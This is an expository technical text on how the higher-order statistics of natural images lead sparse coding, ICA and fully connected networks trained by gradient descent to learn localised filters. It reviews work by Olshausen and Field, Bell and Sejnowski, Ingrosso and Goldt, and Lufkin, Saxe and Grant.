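All the waves cross zero on the way up at $x_0$, and together they make a sharp step. If each wave slides along the ring by its own random amount, the waves keep their strengths but the step disappears.

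Suppose a collection of images contains this step equally often at every position. Moving the step changes the phase $\varphi_3$ of the three-cycle wave three times as much as it changes the phase $\varphi_1$ of the one-cycle wave, and $\varphi_3 = 3\varphi_1$ in every image. Each phase still takes every value equally often, and the two waves are uncorrelated, as they would be if the phases were independent.

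The relation between the phases can be detected with a product of four factors, $\cos^3\!\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_3$, which averages $1/8$ when $\varphi_3 = 3\varphi_1$ and zero when the phases are unrelated. Swapping bright and dark adds half a cycle to both phases and leaves the product unchanged, so dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark steps don't cancel in the average. An edge therefore creates a fourth-order dependency, which covariance can't detect because it averages products of only two factors.

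This suggests a control experiment called phase scrambling. The researcher splits a photograph into waves, keeps the strength of each one, replaces its phase with a random number and adds the waves back together. This preserves the covariances but destroys the edges. Bell and Sejnowski point out that an image without its phase information looks like noise, whereas a photograph remains recognisable after whitening, which evens out the strengths and keeps the phases.

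Olshausen and Field applied this control to all 64 principal components of 8 by 8 pixel patches of natural scenes. Noise with the same amplitude spectrum but random phases gave components that looked identical. This confirms that the bar and edge shapes in early PCA work were not evidence of edges in the photographs.

Scrambling is a slightly weaker control than a Gaussian clone. Each scrambled photograph keeps its own overall contrast, so every filter still gives larger outputs for high-contrast pictures than for low-contrast ones. The outputs pooled over many pictures can therefore have heavy tails even though no edges are left. Edges and these variations in contrast both help make photographs non-Gaussian, but only the edges could favour an oriented filter.

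### Sparse coding

Sparse coding represents each image patch as a sum of a few patterns from a learned set. Olshausen and Field write a patch $I(x,y)$ as

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\, b_i(x,y),$$

where the patterns $b_i$, called basis functions, are the same for all patches, and the coefficients $a_i$ differ from patch to patch. Learning minimises a cost with two terms:

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i b_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

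The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity spread over many coefficients, with $\lambda$ setting its weight and $\sigma$ its scale. In the main experiment $S(z) = \log(1+z^2)$. For example, the coefficient pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(\sqrt2, 0)$ have the same sum of squares, but with $\sigma = 1$ the penalty is $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$ for the first pair and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for the second, so concentrating the activity in one coefficient lowers the penalty. Olshausen and Field also tried $|z|$ and $-e^{-z^2}$, with qualitatively similar results.

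The algorithm alternates between two kinds of update. For each patch it holds the basis functions fixed and adjusts the coefficients until the cost almost stops falling. After every 100 patches it changes the basis functions by a small step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta b_i(x,y) = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[\,I(x,y) - \hat I(x,y)\,]\big\rangle ,$$

where $\hat I$ is the reconstruction. Each basis function moves towards whatever the reconstruction lacked in the patches where its coefficient was active. Olshausen and Field also kept rescaling the basis functions so that all coefficients had equal variance. Otherwise the penalty could fall simply because the basis functions grew and the coefficients shrank.

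The objective function does not refer to edges, position or angle, and Olshausen and Field used three artificial datasets to confirm that the algorithm does not favour any particular shape. They built the images in the first dataset from a few active pixels, in the second from a few gratings that filled the image, and in the third from a few Gabor functions. Starting from random basis functions, the algorithm recovered pixels, gratings and Gabor functions respectively.

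Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten 512 by 512 photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Before training, they flattened the images' spectrum and suppressed the highest frequencies. After about 400,000 patch presentations, the vast majority of the functions were localised and oriented, and together they covered a range of positions, orientations and scales. The functions that were not localised were the low-frequency ones. When Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's response with single spots of light, the receptive fields closely resembled the basis functions.

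The learned basis functions matched simple cells reasonably well but not exactly. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in the cortex, and their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2. The excess kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, up from 7.0 with random basis functions. The penalty alone produces the 7.0, because it pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the basis functions are, so only the increase comes from learning on photographs.

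### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski also modeled a patch as a sum of patterns, but they looked for a square matrix $W$ of filters whose outputs $u = Wx$ are statistically independent, so that the value of one output gives no information about the others. Whitening makes the outputs uncorrelated but leaves open which mixing matrix $R$ to use in $W = RC^{-1/2}$. Independence is a stronger requirement that can settle the choice.

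Their method, infomax, passes each output through an S-shaped function, $y_i = 1/(1+e^{-u_i})$, and adjusts $W$ to maximise the joint entropy of the results. Entropy measures unpredictability. For quantities that must lie between 0 and 1, the joint entropy is highest when each takes all values equally often and none of them helps to predict another. In an efficient form, the learning rule is

$$\Delta W \propto \big[\,I + (1-2y)\,u^\top\big]\,W ,$$

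where $I$ is now the identity matrix. Learning settles when the bracket averages to zero. For two different units $i$ and $j$, this means $\langle (2y_i - 1)\,u_j\rangle = 0$. Expanding the S-shaped function for small outputs gives

$$2y_i - 1 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{u_i}{2}\right) = \frac{u_i}{2} - \frac{u_i^3}{24} + \dots ,$$

so the condition includes the fourth-order average $\langle u_i^3 u_j\rangle$ as well as the covariance $\langle u_i u_j \rangle$. If $2y_i-1$ were simply proportional to $u_i$, only the covariance would remain and the rule would do no more than whiten. The curve in the function is what makes the rule sensitive to edges.

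If the S-shaped function matches the cumulative distribution of the components, maximising the joint entropy also minimises the dependence among the outputs. If it doesn't match, the solution may differ from the independent one. Bell and Sejnowski chose the function in advance because, in their experience, it works for heavy-tailed components. They also warn that a set of truly independent filters may not exist.

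They trained on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They then compared the result with the principal components and symmetric whitening filters of the same patches.

| Filters | Extent | Orientation | Mean excess kurtosis of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Whole patch | Many are striped | 3.74 |
| Symmetric whitening | One-pixel centre with a surround | None | 4.5 |
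| Independent components | Small part of the patch | Mostly oriented | 10.04 |

Random starting weights and unwhitened patches gave qualitatively similar filters, though training took much longer. Bell and Sejnowski roughly sorted the 144 filters by eye in *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, a shorter account of the same experiment. They counted 106 oriented filters (37 vertical, 34 horizontal and 35 diagonal), 37 small checkerboards and one filter that responded to overall brightness. The diagonal filters were not exact rotated copies of the vertical and horizontal ones, because the square patches made them longer.

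Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were tuned to fine detail, whereas Olshausen and Field's basis functions covered many scales. Much of this difference came from how the images were prepared and from comparing filters with basis functions. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed images, it produced localised, Gabor-like basis functions at several scales.

### Sampling patches supplies the translation symmetry

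Neither experiment shared weights between units. Each of Olshausen and Field's 192 basis functions had its own 256 weights, and each of Bell and Sejnowski's 144 filters had its own 144. But the way they chose the training patches had some of the same effect as convolution in a network.

A 512 by 512 photograph contains 497 × 497 = 247,009 different 16 by 16 patches. Every pixel away from the borders belongs to 256 of them, once at each position in the window. When an experimenter draws patches at random, any edge in the photograph is as likely to land in one corner of the window as in another, so a unit tuned to the top left learns from the same statistics as a unit tuned to the bottom right. Separate filters can then learn similar features in different places without convolution, which uses the same filter at every position.

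Sampling random patches also produces many training examples from a few photographs, since ten pictures provided 400,000 presentations. A fully connected network that receives whole photographs, each in one fixed frame, gets neither benefit, because its training data are only as translation-invariant as the collection itself and each photograph provides only one example. The patch window also imposes a form of local connectivity, since no unit receives input from a region more than 12 or 16 pixels across. The localised filters are still informative, because they are smaller than the window. But the experiments don't show whether a network with millions of weights connected to a full photograph would learn the same filters. The comparison with biology has a similar gap, as Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge, because eye movements and the layout of the cortex sample images very differently from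 random patch selection, and a more realistic model could give different results.

*Learning Sparse Filter Bank Transforms with Convolutional ICA* (Ballé and Simoncelli, 2014) directly compares shared and unshared weights. Ordinary "block" ICA on 16 by 16 patches learns 256 separate filters, or 65,536 weights. The convolutional version learns 16 filters of the same size, or 4,096 weights, and applies each at every fourth pixel in both directions, which also gives 256 outputs per 16 by 16 area. The algorithm alternates between making each filter's outputs more heavy-tailed and rescaling the filters so that together they preserve the whitened image.

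The convolutional filters were oriented and selective for spatial frequency, like block ICA filters, and their outputs were slightly more heavy-tailed overall despite having 16 times fewer weights. The sparsest outputs of the two methods were about equally heavy-tailed. The difference arose because block ICA also had some much less sparse outputs, which tended to come from filters near the edge of the patch, where the boundary cuts through image structure. Convolution removes that boundary. Oriented filters appeared with or without weight sharing, which reduced the number of parameters and avoided an artefact of the patch window.

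Learning itself seems able to produce copies of a filter at different positions. Some of the fine-scale filters among the 16 looked like copies of one another, shifted by less than the four-pixel spacing at which the network applied them. The architecture did not require these copies, but learning used some of the few filters to cover positions that the coarse grid skipped.

### Other algorithms find similar filters

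Sparse coding and ICA are closely related, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, compared them with three other algorithms:

- a sparse autoencoder, which is a neural network trained to reproduce its input while few of its hidden units are active;
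- a restricted Boltzmann machine, which is a probabilistic model with hidden units;
- K-means clustering, which represents each patch by the nearest of a fixed number of prototypes.

Saxe and colleagues trained all five algorithms on whitened patches from Olshausen and Field's ten photographs. For a broad range of settings, every algorithm learned localised filters selective for spatial frequency. They then compared the filters from the best-fitting settings with simple cells in macaque monkeys on five measures, including length and sharpness of orientation tuning. All five algorithms roughly matched the cells on every measure except preferred spatial frequency, but none produced the round, single-blob receptive fields that some cells have. No algorithm was clearly the best. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes a model that also learned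 filters similar to those of ICA, from randomly sampled 14 by 14 patches.

The agreement on shape deserves some caution, because Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and selected the settings that best fitted the cortical data. They also chose algorithms that learn sparse representations and were already known to produce Gabor-like filters. The comparison therefore shows that the details of a sparse method matter little, but not that methods without a preference for sparseness would give similar results.

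A second experiment in the same study tested where the learned orientations come from. Kittens raised wearing goggles that pass mainly one orientation develop an excess of cortical cells tuned to it. Saxe and colleagues imitated the goggles by removing other orientations from some of the training images. All five algorithms then learned an excess of filters at the remaining orientation. The distribution of orientations among the learned filters therefore depends on their distribution in the images.

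### How much oriented filters gain

Bell and Sejnowski, following the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, interpreted edge detectors as a way to reduce redundancy, meaning the statistical dependence among a set of outputs. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much redundancy the oriented filters remove and found that it is very little. Their measure was the multi-information,

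$$\sum_i H(u_i) - H(u_1, \dots, u_n),$$

where $H$ is entropy. It is zero when the outputs are independent. The joint entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions, but it is the same for all the transforms they compared, because they scaled each one to preserve volume. Differences between transforms therefore depend only on the entropies of single outputs.

Their baseline was whitening with a random mixing matrix $R$, which produces filters with no regular shape. On 7 by 7 pixel greyscale patches, it removed 3.125 bits of redundancy per output. The other choices of $R$ removed the following additional amounts.

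| Filters | Further reduction, bits per output | Share of total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening | 0.026 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 0.035 | 1.1% |
| Independent components | 0.077 | 2.4% |

For colour patches, independent components accounted for 3.2%, and larger patches did not increase the advantage. Earlier studies had reported much larger gains. Eichhorn and colleagues argue that one estimate of 15 to 20% was too high because the images used had already been filtered in a way that removed many of the pairwise correlations. They could not reproduce another estimate, of more than 100% for colour images, on the same data.

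They then fitted a spherically symmetric model, in which the shape of the filters makes no difference. It assumes that whitened patches vary in length, which is roughly their contrast, and that all directions are equally likely. The model has two adjustable parameters, while ICA has more than a thousand. It still improved the fit to greyscale patches over random whitening by more than three times as much as ICA did.

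A shuffling test confirmed that the ICA outputs are far from independent. Eichhorn and colleagues shuffled each output separately across patches, which destroys any dependence among the outputs, and then converted the shuffled values into the outputs of random filters. These were almost Gaussian, as sums of many independent values should be, whereas the outputs of random filters on real patches have heavy tails. In photographs many outputs are large or small together, and a linear filter can't remove that dependence, whatever its orientation.

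The numbers are strong evidence against redundancy reduction as the reason for edge detectors, at least among linear filters. Eichhorn and colleagues don't conclude that higher-order structure in photographs is negligible, since published estimates of its total vary widely. They expected nonlinear models to capture more of it, but in their early results orientation contributed little. Oriented filters combined with divisive normalisation, which divides each output by a measure of overall contrast, gave an improvement of about 10%, and normalisation alone did only 2% worse.

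The objection is weaker against the claim that image statistics lead a learner to oriented filters, because a small gain can still determine which filters are best. If whitened photographs were exactly spherically symmetric, every choice of $R$ would be equally good, and ICA would find shapeless filters that differed from run to run. Instead, ICA finds oriented filters from random starting weights, and its small advantage over random whitening is about a hundred times the uncertainty that Eichhorn and colleagues report. But a different objective could easily outweigh such a small advantage. When Eichhorn and colleagues measured how accurately each code reconstructs the pixels from a limited number of bits, principal components did better than independent ones.

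The filters might also be an artefact of the false assumption that the outputs are independent. Karklin and Lewicki (2005), in *Is Early Vision Optimized for Extracting Higher-order Dependencies?*, tested a model without that assumption. The model resembles sparse coding, but it allows the variances of the coefficients to rise and fall together from patch to patch, in patterns learned along with the basis functions. It can represent spherically symmetric distributions as well as the star-shaped ones that independent sparse coefficients produce.

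Karklin and Lewicki's model, which allows for shared changes in contrast, still learned localised, oriented filters when trained on unwhitened 20 by 20 patches of outdoor scenes. The filters covered a wider range of scales and phases than those from ordinary sparse coding on the same images. Ordinary sparse coding gave mostly edge detectors with a single cycle of light and dark, while their model also gave line detectors. Karklin and Lewicki did not measure how much the filter shapes contributed to the model's fit, so the gain from orientation may be as small in their model as it is in ICA.

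## How gradient descent turns non-Gaussian inputs into localised filters

Sparse coding and ICA find localised filters by optimising for sparse or independent outputs. A classifier's objective measures only how far the network's answers are from the labels. Earlier attempts to get local filters out of fully connected classifiers relied on pruning, which deletes weights, or on special regularisation. Artificial images make it easier to see what ordinary training can do, because researchers control the images' statistics.

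### Telling two correlation lengths apart

Ingrosso and Goldt made their images in two steps. They first drew a Gaussian image $z$ in which each pixel has variance 1 and the covariances fall off with distance. In one dimension the formula is

$$\langle z_i z_j \rangle = e^{-(|i-j|/\xi)^2},$$

where $\xi$ is the correlation length. The image wraps around at its borders, so its statistics are exactly translation-invariant. They then passed each pixel through the error function, which is S-shaped:

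$$x_i = \frac{\operatorname{erf}(g z_i/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)}.$$

The gain $g$ controls how sharply the values saturate, and $Z(g)$ rescales the pixels to variance 1. At a small gain the function is almost a straight line, and the image stays nearly Gaussian. At $g=1$ the pixel values are spread evenly between two limits, with an excess kurtosis of $-1.2$. At a very large gain almost every pixel is fully bright or dark, the excess kurtosis approaches $-2$, and the image becomes uniform patches with sharp edges.

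The network had to sort 28 by 28 pixel images into two classes that differed only in correlation length, 2.8 pixels in one and 5.6 in the other. A single pixel carries no information about the class, because its distribution is the same in both. The covariances differ, so a network could solve the task without higher-order statistics.

The network was fully connected, with 100 hidden units that each had a weight for all 784 pixels, and its output was the average of their activities. Ingrosso and Goldt trained it by gradient descent on a new image at every step, and it reached an accuracy above 98%. About half of the hidden units learned to detect the longer correlation length and had localised filters. The other half detected the shorter correlation length, and their filters were mixtures of a few high-frequency waves covering the whole image.

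Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian clones of the two classes, whose covariances matched those of the images after the error function was applied. Accuracy was slightly lower, and the units again split into two equal groups, but all the filters were mixtures of waves and none was localised. The higher-order statistics therefore changed the kind of solution the network found, even though the covariances alone were enough for nearly the same accuracy.

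### Measuring localisation

To follow localisation during training, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a measure from physics:

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

If $n$ weights are equal and the rest are zero, the IPR is $1/n$. Here are some typical values for a filter with 100 weights.

| Filter | Calculation | IPR |
|---|---|---|
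| All weights equal | 100 / 100² | 0.01 |
| Sinusoid across the whole filter | 37.5 / 50² | 0.015 |
| Random Gaussian weights | about 300 / 100² | about 0.03 |
| Five equal weights, the rest zero | 5 / 5² | 0.2 |
| One non-zero weight | 1 / 1² | 1 |

The numbers for the sinusoid come from averaging over its cycle, which gives 1/2 for the square and 3/8 for the fourth power. A filter that changes from random weights into a wave therefore ends with a lower IPR than it started with. The IPR doesn't depend on where the large weights are, so five scattered over the image give the same 0.2 as five neighbouring ones. Ingrosso and Goldt also inspected the filters themselves, which shows where the large weights are.

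The IPR is closely related to the excess kurtosis of a unit's summed input. If the pixels are independent and each has excess kurtosis $\kappa$, then

$$\text{excess kurtosis of } w\cdot x = \kappa \times \mathrm{IPR}(w).$$

The distribution of the filter's output therefore takes on the shape of the pixel distribution only as the filter localises. This holds only roughly for the images with two correlation lengths, because their neighbouring pixels are correlated.

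### Tiling, and the match with a convolutional network

Ingrosso and Goldt also checked whether the localised filters covered the image, since filters at a single place would be of little use. In two dimensions, the filters' centres were spread over the whole image. The pattern was clearer in one dimension, where a network with 301 hidden units learned from rows of 100 pixels. Once the number of hidden units is comparable to the number of pixels, the localised filters tile the row.

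The localised filters also had nearly the same shape. Ingrosso and Goldt first compared filters with a similarity measure that ignores position, which separated them into a localised cluster and an oscillating one. The measure discards the phases of a filter's component waves, so it alone can't distinguish a localised filter from a phase-scrambled version of it. More convincingly, when Ingrosso and Goldt shifted five randomly chosen localised filters to a common centre, the filters closely resembled both one another and the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The convolutional filters kept the same shape for kernel sizes from 9 to 59 pixels.

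The fully connected network thus came close to weight sharing without a rule that imposed it, but it needed about ten million training examples for rows of only 100 pixels. The result also depended somewhat on the setup. Ingrosso and Goldt had fixed the weights from the hidden units to the output. When they trained these weights too, localised filters appeared early and later picked up an additional oscillation. With a different activation function and error measure, some units became localised while others learned fast or slow waves.

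Translation symmetry means that no position is better than another for a localised filter, so small random differences in the starting weights determine where each one forms. In a network with a single hidden unit, the noise from training on batches of only ten examples made the localised filter drift along the row and sometimes jump to a new position. Ingrosso and Goldt suggest that units in larger networks repel one another, which may help spread the filters out, but they did not work out this part of the theory.

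### The equation for a single neuron

One hidden unit is enough to produce a localised filter, and its training is simple enough to analyse. Ingrosso and Goldt approximated the unit's S-shaped activation function by the cubic $\alpha_1 h - \tfrac{\alpha_3}{3}h^3$, where $h = w\cdot x + b$ and $b$ is a fixed bias. They then averaged the gradient descent update over the inputs. The images are as likely as their negatives, so products of an odd number of pixels average to zero. After dropping a fifth-order term in the weights, they obtained

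$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac12\sum_{\mu}\Big[c_2^\mu\, C^\mu w + c_4\, T^\mu w^{3}\Big], \qquad (T w^3)_i = \sum_{a,b,c} T_{abci}\,w_a w_b w_c .$$

The sum runs over the two classes $\mu$. For each class, $C^\mu$ is the covariance matrix and $T^\mu$ contains the average products of four pixels. The constants $c_2^\mu$ and $c_4$ depend on the activation function, the bias and the output weight, and $c_2^\mu$ also depends on the label.

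Replacing $T$ by the fourth-order cumulant $\Delta T$ plus the three products of covariances separates the higher-order part from the pairwise part. Each product of covariances contributes $q\,Cw$, where $q = w^\top C w$ is the variance of the neuron's summed input, so the equation becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac12\sum_{\mu}\Big[(c_2^\mu + 3c_4 q^\mu)\, C^\mu w + c_4\, \Delta T^\mu w^{3}\Big].$$

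(Ingrosso and Goldt's printed version omits the factor of 3, which does not affect the argument.)

The term with $C^\mu w$ is the only one left for Gaussian data. With $b=-1$, as in their calculations, and an output weight of 1, $c_2$ is about $+1.17$ for the class with the long correlation length and $-0.43$ for the other. The neuron therefore strengthens patterns that vary a lot in the long-range class and weakens those that vary a lot in the short-range class. Both covariance matrices have waves as eigenvectors, so each wave in the filter grows or shrinks separately. Training can settle only when every wave of frequency $f$ either has zero weight or satisfies

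$$\sum_\mu \lambda_f^\mu\,(c_2^\mu + 3c_4 q^\mu) = 0,$$

where $\lambda_f^\mu$ is the variance of that wave in class $\mu$. This condition requires a particular ratio between the variances in the two classes. Most frequencies have a different ratio, so only a few waves survive, and a filter made of a few waves extends across the whole image.

The cumulant term behaves differently because it contains the cube of the weights. If the pixels are nearly independent, it reduces to $c_4\kappa w_i^3$ for each weight, where $\kappa$ is the pixels' excess kurtosis. At $b=-1$, $c_4$ is about $-0.11$, and two-valued pixels have $\kappa=-2$, so the product $c_4\kappa$ is positive and the term makes large weights grow. A weight twice as large as another receives an update eight times as large from this term. A few weights therefore outgrow the rest, and the filter localises. The sign of the term depends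 on the bias, because $c_4$ is positive when $b$ is between about $-0.89$ and $0.89$. Ingrosso and Goldt report that their results do not depend on the exact value of the bias.

They confirmed the role of the cumulant by solving the equation numerically. With both terms, the filter became more localised as the gain increased. Without the cumulant term, the IPR was negligible at every gain.

### Tensor decomposition

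When pixels are correlated, large weights do not grow one at a time but as groups of neighbours. The shape of these groups comes from the structure of the cumulant. A covariance matrix is a sum of outer products of its eigenvectors, and one can similarly approximate the fourth-order cumulant, an array with four indices, by a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta T_{ijkl} \approx \sum_{k'=1}^{r} \gamma_{k'}\, u_{k',i}\,u_{k',j}\,u_{k',k}\,u_{k',l}.$$

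The vectors $u_{k'}$ are the factors of the decomposition, and $\gamma_{k'}$ are their strengths. Inserting this sum into the equation for the neuron turns the cumulant term into

$$c_4\sum_{k'} \gamma_{k'}\,(u_{k'}\cdot w)^3\, u_{k'} .$$

If $c_4\gamma_{k'}$ is positive, the filter moves towards each factor in proportion to the cube of its current overlap with that factor. If the filter's initial overlap with one factor is slightly larger than with the others, the difference therefore grows quickly.

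In the artificial images, the main factors are localised bumps, which tile the row much as the filters of a large network do. Only nearby pixels are related, so the cumulant of four pixels is close to zero unless all four are near each other. When Ingrosso and Goldt started the neuron's weights close to one of the bumps, the neuron learned a localised filter that overlapped strongly with that bump. As they varied the correlation length, the width of the learned filter followed the width of the leading factor. The filters were somewhat narrower than the factor because Ingrosso and Goldt computed the factor from the correlated class alone, while the neuron learned from both classes.

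Estimating these factors takes many examples. With too few, random fluctuations in the measured cumulant hide the localised structure.

### Why higher-order effects appear late

The equation also explains why a network learns from the covariance before the higher-order cumulants. If 400 random starting weights have squares that add up to 1, each square is about 1/400. For nearly independent pixels, the covariance term is proportional to $w_i$ and the cumulant term to $w_i^3$, so the cumulant term is smaller by a factor of several hundred. The two terms can become comparable only after the covariance term is nearly balanced or some weights have grown much larger than the rest.

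Ingrosso and Goldt observed this sequence in a network with eight hidden units and 400 pixels. They compared its test error with a theory that assumes the hidden units' summed inputs are Gaussian. The theory was accurate only for roughly the first 40,000 training steps. At that point, the IPR of the filters began to rise, and the excess kurtosis of the summed inputs, which had been close to zero, became negative. Until then, a network trained on Gaussian clones performed just as well on the original images as the network trained on those images.

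Some theories of learning replace the data with Gaussian data of the same covariance. This works well at the start of training but fails when localised filters form.

### The sign of the kurtosis

Two-valued pixels are an extreme case, and the pixels in Ingrosso and Goldt's images always have zero or negative excess kurtosis. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) asked which non-Gaussian distributions lead to localisation. They kept the task of telling two correlation lengths apart but used a single neuron with the activation function $\max(w\cdot x, 0)$ and no bias. The labels were 1 for the class with the longer correlation length and 0 for the other.

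Their derivation rests on a different use of the Gaussian approximation. The gradient for weight $i$ involves the average of pixel $x_i$ over the inputs that switch the neuron on. Lufkin and colleagues held $x_i$ fixed and assumed that the neuron's summed input is Gaussian given that value. This is reasonable early in training, when the sum has many small contributions. They then averaged over the actual distribution of $x_i$, which keeps the non-Gaussian shape of the pixels in the result. For a large number of pixels, the weights change according to

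$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w, \qquad \varphi(a) = \Big\langle x\,\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{x\,a}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\Big)\Big\rangle .$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, $\tau$ is the learning rate, and the average in $\varphi$ is over the values of one pixel in class 1. For pixels with variance 1, the $i$-th entry of the argument of $\varphi$, $a_i$, is the correlation between pixel $i$ and the neuron's summed input.

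Lufkin and colleagues call $\varphi$ the amplifier. The other term contains only covariances and mainly limits the size of the weights, so the shape of $\varphi$ decides whether the filter localises. For pixels with variance 1 and small $a$,

$$\varphi(a) \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left[a - \frac{\kappa}{6}\,a^3\right].$$

If the excess kurtosis $\kappa$ is negative, the amplifier grows faster than linearly, so pixels that already correlate strongly with the neuron gain disproportionately more weight. Nearby pixels have similar correlations with the neuron, so the weights in a neighbourhood grow together at the expense of the rest. If $\kappa$ is positive, the amplifier flattens out and large weights lose their advantage.

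The full formula gives the following values for three distributions with variance 1. In the heavy-tailed example, a pixel is zero with probability 5/6 and $\pm\sqrt6$ otherwise.

| Pixel distribution | Excess kurtosis | $\varphi(0.3)$ | $\varphi(0.5)$ | $\varphi(0.9)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, $+1$ and $-1$ | −2 | 0.247 | 0.436 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.239 | 0.399 | 0.718 |
| Mostly zero, occasionally large | 3 | 0.228 | 0.344 | 0.408 |

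Tripling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the amplifier by 3.9 for two-valued pixels, exactly 3 for Gaussian pixels and 1.8 for heavy-tailed pixels.

Lufkin and colleagues conclude from this analysis that the neuron learns a localised filter if the pixels' excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, but not if it is sufficiently positive. They support this claim with simulations and do not state it as a theorem. When the excess kurtosis is near zero, its sign alone does not determine whether the filter is localised, because the amplifier can lie below the straight line for small correlations and above it for large ones.

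The simulations used Ingrosso and Goldt's images and a second family whose pixel kurtosis the researchers could make positive or negative. Across 30 random starts at each setting, the IPR was close to its maximum of 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and near zero when it was positive. The two families gave very similar curves, which suggests that kurtosis matters more than other details of the data.

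Lufkin and colleagues also ran a harder test, which was to predict where the filter would form. They used data from the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which each site is $+1$ or $-1$ and tends to agree with its neighbours. They integrated their equation from 28 sets of starting weights and trained a neuron from each. The predicted and actual peaks were at the same pixel in 26 runs and far apart in the other two. The approximation breaks down once a few weights dominate the sum, but the position of the peak has usually been decided by then.

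The rule mostly held in larger networks. With ten hidden units and fixed output weights, the filters were sharply localised when the pixels had an excess kurtosis of $-0.93$ and were slow waves when it was $3.28$. When the output weights were also trained, some filters stayed oscillatory even for data with negative excess kurtosis.

### Non-Gaussian data that produce waves

Non-Gaussian inputs do not always lead to localised filters, although Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments could suggest that they do. Heavy-tailed pixels are one counterexample, and Lufkin and colleagues proved that a broad class, the elliptical distributions, provides more. An elliptical distribution has ellipses as its contours of equal probability. One can sample from it by drawing a point uniformly on a sphere, multiplying it by a random length and stretching the result with a fixed matrix. The Gaussian is one example,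 and other choices of the random length give tails of any heaviness.

For elliptical data, the distribution of the neuron's summed input $w\cdot x$ has the same shape for every filter, and only its width, $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, changes. The average error therefore depends on the filter only through the covariances, as it does for Gaussian data. When training settles, every wave with non-zero weight must have the same ratio of variances in the two classes. If each frequency has a different ratio, which Lufkin and colleagues say seems always to hold in practice, only one frequency remains and the filter is a sinusoid.

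They trained the neuron on three elliptical distributions, and the filters it learned matched sinusoids to within 4% to 10%, counting a constant as a sinusoid with zero cycles. One of the three was a Student-t distribution with tails so heavy that its kurtosis is infinite, which gives the neuron's summed input infinite kurtosis whatever the filter looks like. So a strongly non-Gaussian output does not show that a filter is localised, and non-Gaussian inputs are not enough to localise it.

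This matters for photographs because Eichhorn and colleagues found that a spherically symmetric model, which is elliptical, fits whitened patches better than ICA does. The differences in contrast that this model captures do not cause a neuron of this type to form a localised filter.

Lufkin and colleagues found that FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, learned localised filters even from data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, well into the range where their neuron learns waves. ICA maximises how far its outputs are from Gaussian, in either direction. For nearly independent pixels, the excess kurtosis of the output is $\kappa$ times the IPR, so its size is greatest for the most localised filter, whether $\kappa$ is positive or negative. A classifier trained by gradient descent doesn't optimise for this, and its activation function and labels combine with the data to favour localisation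 for only one sign of $\kappa$. ICA's success on photographs therefore doesn't by itself predict what a fully connected classifier will learn from them.

### No orientation

The localised filters in these models are not oriented, which is the most important difference between them and an oriented feature family. Lufkin and colleagues report observing neither orientation nor phase selectivity. Each filter is a bump that responds to a bright or dark patch in one place but not to an edge at a particular angle.

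Much of the theory uses one-dimensional inputs, where orientation has no meaning, but the two-dimensional versions do not produce oriented filters either. At high gain, the two-dimensional images consist of bright and dark patches with sharp boundaries at all angles. But the labels depend on the size of the patches, not the angle of their boundaries, and a filter that adds up neighbouring pixels already provides good evidence of size. A task that depends on contours might produce oriented filters from the same images, but neither study tried one.

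Lufkin and colleagues mention two other possible routes. When they preprocessed the images with centre-surround filters like those of the retina, the learned filters developed separate positive and negative regions, though they could not analyse this case mathematically. They also cite earlier work connecting orientation selectivity with noise in a population of neurons. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) lists as an open challenge constructing artificial data from which a learner would acquire filters that are both localised and oriented.

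### Whether photographs fit the assumptions

Lufkin and colleagues assume that images have translation invariance, weak dependence between distant pixels, and the same probability as their negatives. They regard all three assumptions as reasonable for photographs, at least after subtracting the mean. Translation invariance is the safest assumption, especially for patches cut from random places.

Weak dependence is more doubtful. It requires pixels a fixed fraction of the image width apart to approach independence as the image gets larger. Photographs are roughly scale-invariant, so a wider view also contains larger objects, and pixels half a width apart may remain related. Pixels within a patch also share contrast, and this dependence does not fade quickly with distance.

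The symmetry between an image and its negative is not exact either. Subtracting the mean does not remove skew, and Ricci and colleagues note that real images have a nonzero third-order cumulant. It is unclear how much this matters for the classifier, because skewed inputs add a term to the neuron's equation that Lufkin and colleagues' derivation excludes.

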